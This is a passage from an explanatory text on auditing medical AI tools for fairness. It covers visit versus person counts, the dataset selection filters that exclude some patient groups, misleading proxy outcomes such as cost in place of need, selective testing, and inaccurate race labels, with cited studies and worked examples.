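| Medicaid or children's programme | 34.4% | 14.0% | 15.1% | 36.4% |
| Uninsured | 62.2% | 13.2% | 9.8% | 14.8% |

The 37% of adults with four or more visits must have made at least 69% of all the visits. That minimum assumes they each went exactly four times and everyone with two or three visits went three times, so the true share is certainly higher. Uninsured people were 14.7% of all the adults, but about 6% of those with four or more visits and 28% of those with none.

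*Key Facts about the Uninsured Population* (2026), from the health policy research organisation KFF, uses a broader measure, whether people saw any doctor or health professional in the past 12 months. In 2024, 46.2% of uninsured adults under 65 had not, compared with 14.7% of those with private insurance and 12.8% of those with public insurance. These levels differ from MACPAC's because the surveys and questions differ, but in both, uninsured people are at least twice as likely as privately insured people to go a whole year without a visit.

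These absences are also related to ethnicity because insurance coverage differs between groups. About 18% of Hispanic people under 65 and 19% of American Indians and Alaska Natives had no insurance in 2024, compared with 10% of Black people, 7% of White people and 6% of Asian people. KFF cites a Congressional Budget Office forecast that changes in law and policy will leave over 14 million more people uninsured in 2034. Recordings from 2024 may therefore represent the patients of 2030 poorly, even at the same clinics.

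It's less clear whether uninsured people are scarce in emergency departments. Cairns and colleagues estimate 35 visits per 100 uninsured people, compared with 21 per 100 privately insured people and 99 per 100 people on Medicaid. In MACPAC's figures, however, about 10% of both uninsured and privately insured adults had been to an emergency room, and few in either group had been more than once. The hospital survey behind the Cairns estimates includes all ages and classifies patients by who was expected to pay for the visit, which may account for part of the difference. An auditor checking whether emergency recordings under-represent the uninsured would get a different answer from each source.

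### Should auditors judge a tool for visits on visits?

A company that sells an AI scribe could object to counting people. Its software works only during visits, so a patient with five visits has five chances of a wrong note. In the example, a high user averages 5 × 0.08 = 0.4 errors a year and a low user only 0.2. Group A has the lower error rate whether the audit counts people or visits, yet it has more errors per person, 0.35 a year against 0.25. Giving a low user's single visit as much weight as someone else's five may then seem arbitrary, and it does little to help a clinic estimate how many notes its doctors will have to correct next month.

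The objection holds for that last question. A clinic that wants to predict errors in its own work should count visits, and so should a developer checking whether a new version makes fewer mistakes in use.

But if a group has fewer errors per person because it makes fewer visits, it is not getting better service. By the same arithmetic, group A gets 3.65 correct notes per person a year and group B gets 1.75. Errors may also do more lasting harm to people who rarely come in. If the scribe leaves out a blood test, the omission may go uncorrected for longer when the patient returns in a year rather than in two months.

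A model that looks for disease can be equally accurate at every visit and still leave large inequalities between people. Suppose the depression model flags 60% of depressed patients at any one visit, in every group. A depressed patient with one visit a year has a 60% chance of being flagged that year. If the model's misses are independent from visit to visit, a depressed patient with five visits has a chance of 1 − 0.4⁵, or 99%. In practice, a model that misses a person once is more likely to miss them again, so the advantage of more visits would be smaller, but an audit that only counted visits would not detect it.

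Ferracane and Konam asked whether some groups get less of a benefit. That question is about people, including those who get nothing because they have no visits. The developer can't be blamed for that lack of benefit as it can for a high error rate, and fixing the model won't solve it. But it matters to a health system or government deciding whether to spend money on a scribe or on getting more people seen. Auditors can report the model's error rates separately from the number of people it reaches.

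| Question | Unit that suits it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the model be wrong at the clinic's next visits? | Visit | 8.75% | 12.5% |
| How well does the model work for the group's average patient? | Person with at least one visit | 11% | 17% |
| How many correct notes does a member of the group get in a year? | Every person, with or without visits | 3.65 | 1.75 |
| Which kinds of speech does the model misclassify? | Utterance | – | – |

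Auditing by utterance suits developers looking for faults, because errors on particular words or accents occur in individual utterances. It is a poor way to judge how well a model serves groups of patients, because it gives more weight to patients who talk more, even though they are no more entitled to a working model than quiet patients.

The choice of unit affects what data the auditors need. To calculate a person-level rate, they have to know which recordings belong to the same patient, or at least how many visits each patient made during the period. Removing patients' identities from a dataset can also remove this information, so someone with access to the original records may need to add a visit count or a coded patient number before the auditors receive the data.

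## Tracing who is missing from medical records and recorded conversations

A person gets into an audit's dataset by passing a series of filters. They have to seek care, and at a site that contributes data. They have to agree to recording or data sharing, and usually their doctor does too. Their record has to hold enough data to meet the researchers' requirements, and it needs a usable outcome label and a demographic tag, such as age or ethnicity. The probability that a member of group a passes all five filters is

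P(S = 1 | A = a) = r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ × r₅,

where each r is the share of the group that passes a filter, among those who passed the earlier ones.

Mild differences between groups at each filter can multiply into a severe overall difference. In this made-up example, the target population has 80,000 people in group A and 20,000 in group B.

| Filter | A passing | B passing | B's rate ÷ A's | A left | B left | B's share |
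|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target population | – | – | – | 80,000 | 20,000 | 20.0% |
| Seeks care | 85% | 75% | 0.88 | 68,000 | 15,000 | 18.1% |
| Goes to a contributing site | 60% | 50% | 0.83 | 40,800 | 7,500 | 15.5% |
| Consents | 80% | 70% | 0.88 | 32,640 | 5,250 | 13.9% |
| Has enough data | 75% | 64% | 0.85 | 24,480 | 3,360 | 12.1% |
| Has a label and a tag | 90% | 80% | 0.89 | 22,032 | 2,688 | 10.9% |

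Group B's pass rate is more than 80% of group A's at every filter, which would satisfy the limit Ferracane and Konam used for their ratios. Over all five filters combined, group B's pass rate is only 49% of group A's.

### Seeking care

Visit rates show which groups see doctors less, and surveys can help explain why. In *Sociodemographic Drivers of Delays in Seeking Medical Care*, Abegaz, Shegena and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 300,820 volunteers in All of Us, a US government research programme. In the previous 12 months, 38.3% had delayed care for at least one of nine reasons. The most common were having to pay out of pocket (16.7%), nervousness about seeing a provider (14.2%) and being unable to get time off work (11.0%).

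The odds of a delay were 44% higher for women than for men, and 39% lower for people with insurance than for people without. The odds also fell steeply with age, and volunteers aged 65 to 74 had about a fifth of the odds of those under 40.

Black, Hispanic and Asian volunteers had somewhat lower odds of delaying care than White volunteers (odds ratios of 0.90, 0.86 and 0.83), but this doesn't show that medical records represent them better. The analysis adjusts for income and insurance, which removes the effect of two of the main reasons some groups get less care. People who have no regular doctor may also not think of themselves as delaying care. Women reported more delays than men even though they make more office visits, so delay is a poor measure of who is missing from medical records.

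Ferracane and Konam suggested distrust of doctors as one reason for fewer visits. In this survey, Black volunteers were less likely than White volunteers to delay care because they were nervous (odds ratio 0.63) and more likely to delay it because they lacked childcare (1.32). But probably few volunteers for medical research distrust doctors. The survey sample was also selective. Fewer than half of the programme's 633,000 participants gave complete answers, and 85% of those who did had a college education.

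### Being seen at a contributing site

In *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research*, Gianfrancesco and Goldstein (2021) use "catchment" to mean the process that determines whose records a site holds. They compare a publicly funded health centre with a large academic hospital in the same area. The hospital may see many patients for specialist care but few for primary care, so the two sites could give quite different estimates of how common a disease is. Either estimate could be wrong for the local community, even though it is correct for the site's own patients.

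Even a patient who visits a contributing site may get most of their care elsewhere. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Develop and validate a fair machine learning model to identify patients*, compared the records of a network of Florida providers with Medicaid claims, the bills that providers send to the insurer. For each patient, they divided the number of outpatient encounters in the records by the number in the claims, did the same for hospital stays, and averaged the two ratios. If a patient had only one kind of encounter, they used that ratio alone. On average, the network's records captured 20% of a patient's encounters, and for 92% of patients they captured less than half.

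The researchers then compared the records alone with records and claims combined for 42 conditions and medicines. The two gave similar results once the records captured about 30% of a patient's encounters. By the paper's counts, 28% of Black patients, 25% of White patients and 17% of Hispanic patients reached that threshold. The paper's text ranks White patients first, apparently because they were the largest group among those who reached it. In Louisiana, where the claims came from a private insurer, Hispanic patients were the most likely to reach the threshold, so auditors can't assume that a pattern from one state holds in another.

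Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, made a similar comparison nationally, matching All of Us participants' electronic health records to claims held by Swoop, a company with data on over 80% of Americans. Of all the diagnoses, procedures and medicines in the two sources, 59.4% fell in months when only one source had any activity for that patient.

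The balance between claims and medical records differed between groups. Hispanic participants had more of their care in the claims, relative to the records, than other participants did, by 20 to 33 items in each category. Older, poorer and less educated participants also had relatively more in the claims. Rural participants had relatively more in the records, perhaps because they had fewer other places to go for care. Uninsured participants did too, probably because they generate few claims. Claims are therefore useful for checking the records of insured patients, but less so for uninsured patients.

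### Consenting to recording

Refusal rates depend heavily on what patients are asked to accept. Godsey, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Documented patient consent for ambient video monitoring technologies in an academic hospital*, examined the consent records of 9,522 patients at a Mayo Clinic hospital in Florida. The hospital asks patients at registration to allow cameras and microphones in their rooms, mainly for safety, and 95.8% agreed. Black patients refused about twice as often as White patients (3.7% versus 1.7%), but the effect on a dataset would be small because 94.2% of Black patients and 96.1% of White patients consented.

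Patients under 45 refused most often (3.2%). Patients aged 75 and over seldom refused (1.3%), but they were the most likely to have no recorded answer (3.3%), possibly because some were too ill or confused to give one. An auditor who counted only refusals would conclude that the oldest patients were the easiest to include.

Research recordings leave out far more people. *Observer* (Johnson, Alasaly and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of filmed primary care visits in Pennsylvania. The team approached 210 patients, and 129 (61%) agreed. They recorded 100 visits, because others fell ill, rescheduled or ran into practical problems. Only three of the patients they contacted had a first language other than English. The paper describes the patients as a convenience sample, drawn from the patients of 13 doctors who had already agreed, yet its abstract calls the result "a representative sample of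 adult primary care data".

In England, *The ‘One in a Million’ study* started with 485 patients. The researchers excluded 64 before asking for consent, because patients had to be adults consulting on their own behalf, fluent in English and able to consent. Another 87 declined. The team recorded 327 consultations, and 300 patients allowed other researchers to use theirs. An auditor who obtained the archive would have recordings of 62% of the original patients, and none of patients who weren't fluent in English.

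Doctors' refusals to take part can exclude many more patients from a dataset than patients' own refusals do. *Are patients’ preferences regarding the place of treatment heard and addressed* draws on a Dutch study from 2007–2008 in which 40 of 93 family doctors agreed to filming, and so did 77.6% of those doctors' patients. If all 93 doctors had the same number of patients, about a third of the patients would have been filmed. The patients who refused were older on average than those who agreed (48 against 43 years) and more often men.

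AI scribes in routine use introduce a different kind of selection, because doctors and patients can decide at each visit whether to use them. According to *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, some doctors don't mention the scribe in certain visits, and patients may ask to turn it off partway through, particularly when they talk about mental or sexual health. The dataset would then still include the patient, but it could lack the minutes of the visit that are most important for a model that looks for depression.

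Surveys about AI scribes give only a rough idea of who would refuse them. In *Patient perspectives on clinicians’ use of ambient AI scribes*, 18.9% of 2,202 Stanford patients did not want their provider to use the scribe at a future visit. But 60% of the respondents were 70 or older, and only 1.5% were under 30, an age group in which refusal was relatively common in the Mayo Clinic's figures.

### Having enough data

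Researchers who reuse medical records often require a minimum amount of data, such as two laboratory results above a certain value. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) examined which patients such rules favour. They needed a measure of health that did not depend mainly on how full a patient's record was, so they used the class that an anaesthesia provider assigns after examining the patient and consulting other sources, such as relatives. Class 1 means the patient is healthy, and class 4 means they have a severe disease that constantly threatens their life.

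The researchers randomly selected 10,000 of the 24,073 eligible cases at three New York hospitals. They counted the days in the previous year on which each patient had laboratory results or medication orders.

| Class | Share of patients | Mean days with laboratory results | Laboratory days, adjusted ratio to class 1 | Medication days, adjusted ratio to class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (healthy) | 22.6% | 2.9 | 1 | 1 |
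| 2 | 47.8% | 3.0 | 1.47 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 5.7 | 3.38 | 4.78 |
| 4 (sickest studied) | 4.6% | 9.4 | 5.05 | 6.85 |

The ratios are adjusted for age, sex, emergency status, type of admission, diagnosis and procedure. Without adjustment, class 4 had only about 3.2 times as many laboratory days as class 1. Pregnancy may explain part of the gap between the adjusted and unadjusted ratios. Patients with pregnancy-related diagnoses made up 19% of the sample and averaged 6.3 laboratory days, more than any other diagnostic category, though many were probably healthy. A rule requiring complete records would therefore favour pregnant women as well as sick people.

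A quarter of the patients had no laboratory results in the whole year, and 54% had no medication orders. Everyone in the study was about to receive an anaesthetic, so healthy people who need no procedure would probably have even less in their records.

A "complete records only" rule can make seriously ill patients overrepresented in a dataset. Suppose 10% of patients are seriously ill, and the rule admits 80% of them but only 30% of everyone else. Out of 100 patients, it admits 8 who are seriously ill and 27 who are not, so the seriously ill make up 23% of the dataset. In *Inherent Bias in Electronic Health Records*, Perets, Stagno and colleagues (2024) call the tendency of sicker people to have more recorded data "informative presence bias".

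The rule can also distort a comparison between groups. If doctors order fewer tests for group B than for equally sick patients in group A, patients in group B must be sicker to be included. The audit then compares group B's severe cases with a milder mix of cases from group A. A model that detects severe cases more easily will seem to serve group B better than it does.

A single requirement can remove almost an entire group from a dataset. In *Equiflow*, Ellen, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) narrowed an intensive care database from 126,750 patients to 17,161 with hardly any change in its ethnic make-up. They then kept only patients with a result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage, which left 1,094. The number of Hispanic patients fell from 666 to 11, and their share from 3.9% to 1.0%. White patients were about four times as likely as Hispanic patients to remain.

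Doctors' decisions about individual patients probably can't account for most of that drop. Ellen and colleagues cite a study of over 37 million emergency visits in which Hispanic patients' odds of getting the test were only about 8% lower than White patients'. Another possibility is that the hospitals with many Hispanic patients seldom entered troponin results in the database.

Automating the filter can add bias. Lee and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a patient's record captured enough of their care, using only the record itself. Among patients whose records were good enough, the model wrongly rejected 60% of Hispanic patients and 35% of White patients. After a correction for fairness, it wrongly rejected 46% of Hispanic patients and 50% of White patients. The gap nearly closed, but largely because the model rejected more White patients.

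### Having a usable label and demographic tag

When auditors split results by group, they often drop people whose group is unknown. This last filter is easy to overlook because these people are already in the dataset. In Yang and colleagues' final sample, race was unknown for 18.5% of participants (45,634 people). Many of them may be Hispanic people who did not choose a race, since the sample included a similar number of Hispanic participants (44,669). If so, dropping them from an audit by race would remove much of the Hispanic group.

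People without a demographic tag can differ from the rest in other ways. At the Mayo Clinic hospital, patients whose race was unknown, undisclosed or in a small category had the lowest consent rate of any group, 93.2%. Labels for a condition can also be missing selectively, for instance when nobody has tested the patient for it.

### Where conversation collections come from

Auditing recorded conversations for fairness depends heavily on what was noted about each patient, which has little to do with the model. Google had one of the largest collections. *Speech recognition for medical conversations* (Chiu, Tripathi and colleagues, 2017) used about 90,000 conversations, or 14,000 hours, from a research organization that had placed recorders in clinics with patients' consent. The conversations covered 151 types of visit. Each was labeled with the type of visit, the doctor's sex and a code for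 the doctor, but not the patient's age, sex or ethnicity.

The researchers' test set had 100 conversations with 100 different doctors, half of them men and half women. They report a word error rate of 19.8% for "male" and 20.4% for "female". Because they describe only the doctors' sex, these figures presumably compare male doctors' conversations with female doctors', and don't show whether the system is equally accurate for male and female patients. The patients could have been mostly women, or mostly old, without anyone noticing.

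The test set also differed from the full collection. The researchers took 64 of the 100 conversations, all from eight disease areas that interested them. They also removed every turn of fewer than five words, because short turns were often badly aligned with the audio. This was sensible for cleaning the data but would be a poor basis for an audit, because patients who speak little English may answer mostly in one or two words.

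DISPLACE-M is a set of Hindi health conversations described in *Benchmarking Speech Systems for Frontline Health Conversations* (E, Meena and colleagues, 2026). Eighty community health workers recorded about 55 hours of conversations in rural and semi-urban parts of two Indian states. They recorded in homes, schools and village meeting places as well as health centres, so the collection can include people who rarely go to a clinic.

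Of the people seeking advice, 85% were female, and most were between 19 and 35. Many of the recordings came from ASHA workers, a government corps of female health workers who already had close relationships with local women. Men usually took longer to win over. Women's health was among the main topics. An audit comparing the sexes would have few men, and those men might be unusually comfortable talking to a health worker. Other people could overhear some conversations, and participants were hesitant at first, so the data also lacks what they left unsaid.

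For *MedDialog*, He, Chen and colleagues (2020) collected about 257,000 English and 1.1 million Chinese consultations from online platforms where patients write to doctors. They point out that the patients vary in age, gender, income, education and much else, and claim that this diversity "greatly minimizes population biases", but they give no figures for any of these characteristics. A dataset can include members of every group even if those members are atypical of their group or present in the wrong proportion.

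In one of the paper's sample consultations, a parent asks about a baby's sore eyes. If the platform recorded the account holder's age or education, the tag would describe the parent rather than the baby.

Logs of conversations with health chatbots also leave people out, but for different reasons than data from doctor visits. Users don't need an appointment, insurance or time off work, so the logs could include some people who never see a doctor. But users do need a device, the ability to describe symptoms in writing and the willingness to share them with a company. Someone who struggles to read may be missing from both the chat logs and the clinic recordings. To measure these gaps, auditors would need to survey a random sample of the population about both doctor visits and chatbot use. The results would show how many people in each group appear in only one source and how many appear in neither.

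### Drawing the flow diagram

Medical papers often include a flow diagram that counts participants after each exclusion, but the diagram usually gives only totals. According to the 2024 review *Reporting of equity in observational epidemiology*, 96% of about 320 studies described participants by at least one characteristic such as sex, ethnicity or education. Only 6% did so in their flow diagrams, and only 4% did so for the participants they lost or excluded.

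Ellen and colleagues wrote free software that adds each group's numbers to the diagram. It starts from the researchers' raw dataset, though, and an audit needs to start earlier:

1. The first box holds the target population, with a count for each group from a census or health survey.
2. Each filter gets its own box, in the order in which people met it, with the number left in each group. Refusals and missing answers need separate counts, as the Mayo Clinic's figures for older patients show.
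3. People whose group is unknown stay in the diagram as a group of their own.
4. If nobody counted the people lost at a filter, the box stays in the diagram, marked "unknown".

The fourth rule will often apply to consent. A company that buys recordings may never learn how many patients declined, so the clinics would have to count refusals by group when they ask for consent.

The auditors can then calculate a representation ratio for each group, which is its share of the dataset divided by its share of the target population:

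R = P(A = a | S = 1) / P(A = a) = P(S = 1 | A = a) / P(S = 1).

In the second form, which follows from Bayes' rule, R is the group's chance of getting into the dataset divided by the average person's chance. In the example with five filters, R is 10.9/20, or 0.54, for group B and 1.11 for group A.

The same calculation for a single filter can reveal losses that are hard to see from a small change in a group's share. When Yang and colleagues excluded All of Us participants who lacked medical records or other necessary data, the Asian share fell from 3.4% to 2.8%, a ratio of 0.82. They saw no major discrepancies, but the exclusions removed 46% of Asian participants, compared with 35% of White participants.

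Ellen and colleagues' software measures such changes with the standardized difference, which for a group's share before and after a filter (p₁ and p₂) is

(p₁ − p₂) / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / 2).

They suggest that values above 0.1 may matter. The value for the Asian participants is about 0.04, well below that threshold. For the Hispanic patients excluded by the troponin rule, it is about 0.19, which researchers conventionally call a small effect. Those patients' representation ratio is 0.26, and this ratio is the better warning sign for small groups.

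### Comparing with a census or survey

A representation ratio is only as reliable as the population figures in its denominator. Those figures should cover the same period, area and age range as the dataset, use the same categories and count the same unit, whether people or visits.

Even a careful comparison may use groups that are defined slightly differently. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* reports on a survey about AI scribes that UC Davis Health in California sent to patients, 21% of whom completed it. White people made up 69% of respondents but 37.3% of clinic patients, a ratio of about 1.85. However, the clinic figure excludes Hispanic people, and the respondent figure may not. The age comparison is between respondents aged 51 and over and patients aged 50 and over. These mismatches are too small to explain such large differences, but they could easily produce a ratio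 of 0.9 or 1.1. The clinic figures also cover only people who had contact with the clinics in the past two years, so these ratios leave out anyone who didn't seek care.

Gianfrancesco and Goldstein point out further problems with using a census. A specialist hospital's patients may come from a different area than the census figures describe, medical records can misstate race and income, and a census has little information about health. To find out whether a dataset has too few depressed men, auditors need a health survey that asked a random sample about depression.

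The choice of target population can change the ratio more than any of these details. Men are 15% of the people seeking advice in DISPLACE-M, so their ratio is 0.3 if the target population is half male, but it might be close to 1 if the target is the people who normally consult these health workers. The 0.3 figure matters for a tool meant for everyone in the villages, and the higher one for a tool that only the health workers' usual clients will use.

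Even a group with a ratio of 1 could consist entirely of frequent visitors. Auditors can check for this by splitting each group in the diagram by a second characteristic likely to affect the model's accuracy, such as the number of visits in the past year. They can't do this for every characteristic, because five ethnic groups, four age bands and three levels of visit frequency already make 60 subgroups at every filter, and many would contain only a few people.

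## Choosing the outcome and the group labels

Even an audit of a random sample can reach the wrong conclusion, because auditors can only compare what someone recorded. The outcome may be a bill, a test result or a diagnosis, and the group label may be what a receptionist entered at registration. A proxy is a recorded variable that auditors use in place of the one they care about.

### Cost in place of need

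The best-known case of a misleading proxy in medicine is a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the program's risk scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the extra care and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

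The program did not use race. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, based on the previous year's insurance claims. The researchers checked its calibration by asking whether Black and White patients with the same score, R, went on to have the same outcomes. The answer depended on the outcome:

E[cost | R, Black] ≈ E[cost | R, White]

E[illness | R, Black] > E[illness | R, White]

At the median score, care cost $5,147 in the following year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients, so the program would have looked fair in an audit that used cost as the outcome. But at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

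The two results differ because health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the gap was $1,801 a year, so even a perfect prediction of cost would have ranked Black patients too low. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the lower spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, including transport, childcare, discrimination and distrust of doctors.

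To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of patients above the 97th percentile who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. However, the simulation used patients' actual health in the year being predicted, which is not available when a model makes its predictions. For a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted.

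| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black patients in its top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model identified both high-cost patients and ill patients reasonably well, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled from the first model to the last.

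The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced cost with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compares the same three outcomes and reports that a measure called AEquity can identify the least biased one using data from only 1,024 patients. Such a tool can help auditors choose between outcomes, but someone must first think of a better outcome and have data on it.

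The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. A condition enters the record only after a doctor diagnoses it, so if Black patients get fewer diagnoses for the same illness, the true gap is even larger than 4.8 to 3.8.

### Outcomes known only for some patients

In the earlier depression example, a psychiatrist interviewed all 1,000 patients. Few real auditors could afford that, and most would rely on diagnoses already in the records. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) describes this as the selective labels problem, in which outcomes are known only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as a doctor's choice to order a test. Statistical methods can estimate the missing outcomes, but only under assumptions about how doctors made those decisions. Auditors who don't use these methods usually either count untested patients as healthy or leave them out.

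Doctors do not test all groups equally. *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias* (Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues, 2024) paired emergency visits by Black and White patients at hospitals in Boston and Ann Arbor, Michigan. The patients in each pair had the same age, sex, main complaint and triage score (a nurse's rating of urgency).

| Test | White patients, Boston | Black patients, Boston | Difference, Boston (points) | Difference, Ann Arbor (points) |
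|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete blood count | 63.0% | 61.3% | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Metabolic panel | 63.2% | 61.7% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Blood culture | 10.3% | 9.5% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Troponin | 17.2% | 19.3% | −2.1 | −2.2 |

The Boston gap in blood counts was 9.1 points before matching, so most of it came from differences in age, complaints and the other matched characteristics. The remaining gaps are small, but Black patients in Boston were still about 8% less likely than similar White patients to get a blood culture, which can reveal a serious infection. If infections were equally common in both groups, and the cultures that weren't taken would have been positive as often as those that were, the recorded infection rate would be about 8% lower for Black patients than for similar White patients.

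The difference is reversed for troponin tests, so auditors can't assume that doctors always test the same group less. The study also can't show which testing rate was right, because some White patients may have had tests they didn't need.

### When missed disease counts as health

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, including 200 with a certain disease. Doctors diagnose all 200 in group A but only 100 in group B, and the records show the other 100 as healthy. A model trained on similar records learns to recognize the kind of case that doctors diagnose, so it flags 80% of diagnosed cases in both groups but only 20% of group B's undiagnosed cases.

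| | Group A | Group B, according to the records | Group B, in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Cases flagged | 160 | 80 | 100 |
| True positive rate | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Non-cases | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| Non-cases flagged | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% | 8.75% |
| False omission rate | 5.3% | 2.4% | 12.0% |

According to the records, the true and false positive rates are the same in both groups, but the model actually finds 80% of group A's cases and 50% of group B's. The false omission rate even seems to favour group B, because 80 of its missed cases are recorded as healthy and so count as true negatives.

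If d is the share of cases that doctors diagnose, the real true positive rate is

d × (rate among diagnosed cases) + (1 − d) × (rate among undiagnosed cases),

which for group B is 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%. The records provide only the rate among diagnosed cases. That rate is correct if the model finds undiagnosed cases just as easily. But then it would flag 80 of group B's undiagnosed cases, the audit would count them all as false alarms, and the recorded false positive rate would rise to 150/900, or 17%. The model would look worse for group B because it had caught disease that doctors missed.

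*A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes experiments on medical images that show when a model learns to overlook undiagnosed cases. Researchers relabelled 25% of one group's positive cases as negative, trained models on the altered labels and tested them on the correct ones. Accuracy did not fall significantly when the two groups were hard to tell apart from the images. The easier they were to tell apart, the more accuracy fell for the underdiagnosed group.

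*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) reports a compatible result from simulated patients. When the groups had the same mix of characteristics and the same signs of disease, unequal testing produced no gap in the model's performance between them. When one group was at higher risk, undertesting that group produced a gap because it contained most of the cases, while undertesting the lower-risk group had little effect. A voice can reveal a speaker's sex, age and first language, so a model trained on recordings could be particularly prone to learning a separate, worse rule for an underdiagnosed group.

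### Leaving out untested patients

Auditors who include only tested patients avoid counting people with undiagnosed disease as healthy, but tested patients can differ greatly from untested ones. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity. All the training patients had undergone catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart to examine its arteries. The models predicted which patients would then have a stent or bypass operation.

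The researchers measured performance with the AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Among catheterized patients, the models' AUCs were between 0.740 and 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 emergency visits by patients who had neither catheterization nor a stress test, and checked who had a major cardiac event within 30 days. For these visits, the AUCs were between 0.381 and 0.478, worse than guessing.

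Schubert and colleagues attribute this to how doctors choose patients for catheterization. Someone with a normal ECG is unlikely to undergo the procedure unless something else is worrying, such as symptoms or a blood test. Catheterized patients with normal ECGs are therefore unusually likely to have disease that the ECG doesn't show, and the model learns to treat a normal ECG as a warning sign.

Models trained on a separate dataset from Chongqing, China, support this explanation. Those trained to recognize particular types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among the untested patients, while one trained to recognize unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Some of the drop in the original models' performance may instead come from the change of outcome, since a cardiac event within 30 days is only a rough sign of disease that doctors missed.

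The researchers did not compare demographic groups. But if doctors wanted stronger evidence before testing women than before testing men, the tested women would differ from the tested men, and this difference could look like unfairness in the model in an audit of tested patients.

### Who recorded the patient's race

American hospitals often record race and Hispanic ethnicity separately, but some put them in one field. In the emergency department study, the Boston hospital listed "Hispanic/Latino" as a race, while the hospital in Ann Arbor, Michigan, did not. A Black Hispanic patient could therefore count as Black in Ann Arbor but Hispanic in Boston, so Chang and colleagues had to leave such patients out of their Boston comparison.

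*Gaps in the Identification of Child Race and Ethnicity* compared the records of 206 children in an emergency department with their parents' answers to a single question covering both race and ethnicity. The records matched the parents' answers for about 93% of non-Hispanic Black children and 92% of non-Hispanic White children. They did not match for any of the 15 non-Hispanic multiracial children or the 16 Hispanic children whose parents selected no race. The question's format may explain some of these mismatches, because a parent who selects only "Hispanic" gives no race for the record to match.

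Staff sometimes guess a patient's race. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* describes places where clerks recorded race by looking at the patient or asked about it in no standard way. Their records overcounted some groups, undercounted others, and overused the category "other". The paper also cites a comparison of health records with patients' own reports. The records had the correct label for 70.9% of Black patients and 83.8% of Hispanic patients, and they seldom put other patients in those groups.

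Error rates in demographic records vary so much that auditors can't use another hospital's figure. *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems* (Freed, Bogan and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 4,333 participants. The child's recorded race exactly matched the parent's answer for 41% to 78% of participants, depending on the health system. *Assessing the accuracy of electronic health record gender identity and REaL data* found a mismatch for only 13% of 117 patients at one medical center. That survey was in English and no participant needed an interpreter, so it may have missed patients whose records were more often wrong.

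Auditors can still score the model on patients with no recorded race, as a separate group. If the model's error rate for them is much higher or lower than for everyone else, dropping them changes the overall error rate and probably the rate for at least one racial group.

### Weight and psychiatric visits as group labels

Ferracane and Konam's conversation audit counted patients as obese if they weighed at least 250 pounds. Doctors usually define obesity as a body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of at least 30. A woman who is 5 feet 4 inches tall reaches an index of 30 at about 175 pounds, and a man who is 5 feet 9 inches tall reaches it at about 203. At 250 pounds, her index is 43 and his is 37.

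The 250-pound rule therefore puts many obese people, especially short people, in the comparison group, which tends to hide a gap. But it also limits the "obese" group to the heaviest patients. If the model does worse the more a patient weighs, this could make the measured gap larger than the real gap between obese people and everyone else. The rule also labels more men than women as obese at the same body mass index, so a difference between the sexes could look like an effect of obesity.

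The same audit counted anyone seeing a psychiatrist as having a mental health problem. Patients who get antidepressants from a family doctor and people whose illness nobody has noticed would fall into the comparison group. The label also describes the visit as much as the patient. Psychiatrists do few physical examinations, so few utterances in their visits belong in the Objective section of the note, which by itself lowers the false omission rate. This probably explains much of the large difference the audit found in favour of psychiatrists' patients.

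### How wrong group labels change a gap

Mixing up two groups usually makes them look more alike. Let p be the share of people recorded in group A who really belong there, and q the same share for group B. If t_A and t_B are the groups' real rates, the recorded rates are

group A: p × t_A + (1 − p) × t_B

group B: q × t_B + (1 − q) × t_A.

Subtracting one from the other gives

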